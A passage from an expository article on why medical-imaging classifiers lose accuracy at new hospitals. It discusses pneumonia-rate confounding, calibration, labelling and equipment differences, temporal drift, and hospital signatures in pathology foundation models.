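To test whether networks exploit this, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on internal and Indiana patients. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, a patient's hospital became a good predictor of disease, and the internal score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates, this is much stronger evidence of an unstable feature than a simple comparison of hospitals.

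The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore makes combined training look worse than it was. Combined training had by far the largest gap of the three, mainly because its internal score was inflated, but it also had the best score in Indiana. Someone who chose the training data with the smallest gap would have picked the NIH data alone, which gave the worst score in Indiana.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Zech and colleagues compared predicted risks with actual rates using a calibration slope, which should be 1. It was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. A doctor who trusted those probabilities would be badly misled, even where the ranking of patients remained fairly accurate.

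### Patients, equipment and labels

Apart from the experiment with pneumonia rates, these comparisons can't show what caused a drop, because several things changed at once. Mount Sinai's patients had a mean age of 63, against 47 at NIH, and about 80% of its X-rays with a recorded type came from portable machines. The labelling methods also differed. In Indiana, people labelled the X-rays from the radiologists' reports. At NIH, a language-processing program labelled them using handwritten rules, and at Mount Sinai another program learned to do so from 405 hand-labelled reports. A classifier could seem to fail at a new hospital because the labels follow a different standard, even if it still detects the same disease.

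Performance may drop even without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on patients from the set used for training and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which extended almost a year later. That drop is about as large as the larger of the two drops between NIH and Mount Sinai. Without a comparison over time at the original hospital, researchers testing a classifier at a new hospital could attribute to the move a drop that would have happened anyway.

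Studies that change one thing at a time could separate these causes. Scanning the same slides on two machines isolates the effect of the equipment, and having the same doctors label both hospitals' images removes labelling differences. Patient mix is harder to isolate, but researchers can match patients by age and severity, much as Zech's group matched pneumonia rates.

### Hospital traces in pathology models

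Pathology foundation models are trained on far more varied slides than the networks trained on three Dutch hospitals, so their features might not depend on which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tests this with a robustness index. For each image, the 50 images with the most similar features are found, and the number with the same cancer type is divided by the number from the same hospital. If 30 share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the ratio is 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type influences the features more than the hospital does.

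Only Virchow2 scored above 1, and all the models represented the hospital to a large extent. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses a different measure, based on how tightly each hospital's slides cluster, and compares it with the robustness index.

A model can encode the hospital without harming the classifiers built on it. As the pneumonia experiment showed, the harm depends on whether the hospital also predicts the label in the training data. A linear classifier gains little from using the hospital if every training hospital has the same share of tumours, but it gains a lot if one is a cancer centre and another mostly screens healthy people. That advantage may disappear or reverse at other hospitals. Some of the clustering could also reflect real differences between patients, which a good model should represent.

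The robustness index therefore can't replace a test at an outside hospital. In experiments by Vardi's group, linear classifiers trained on foundation-model features still lost accuracy there.
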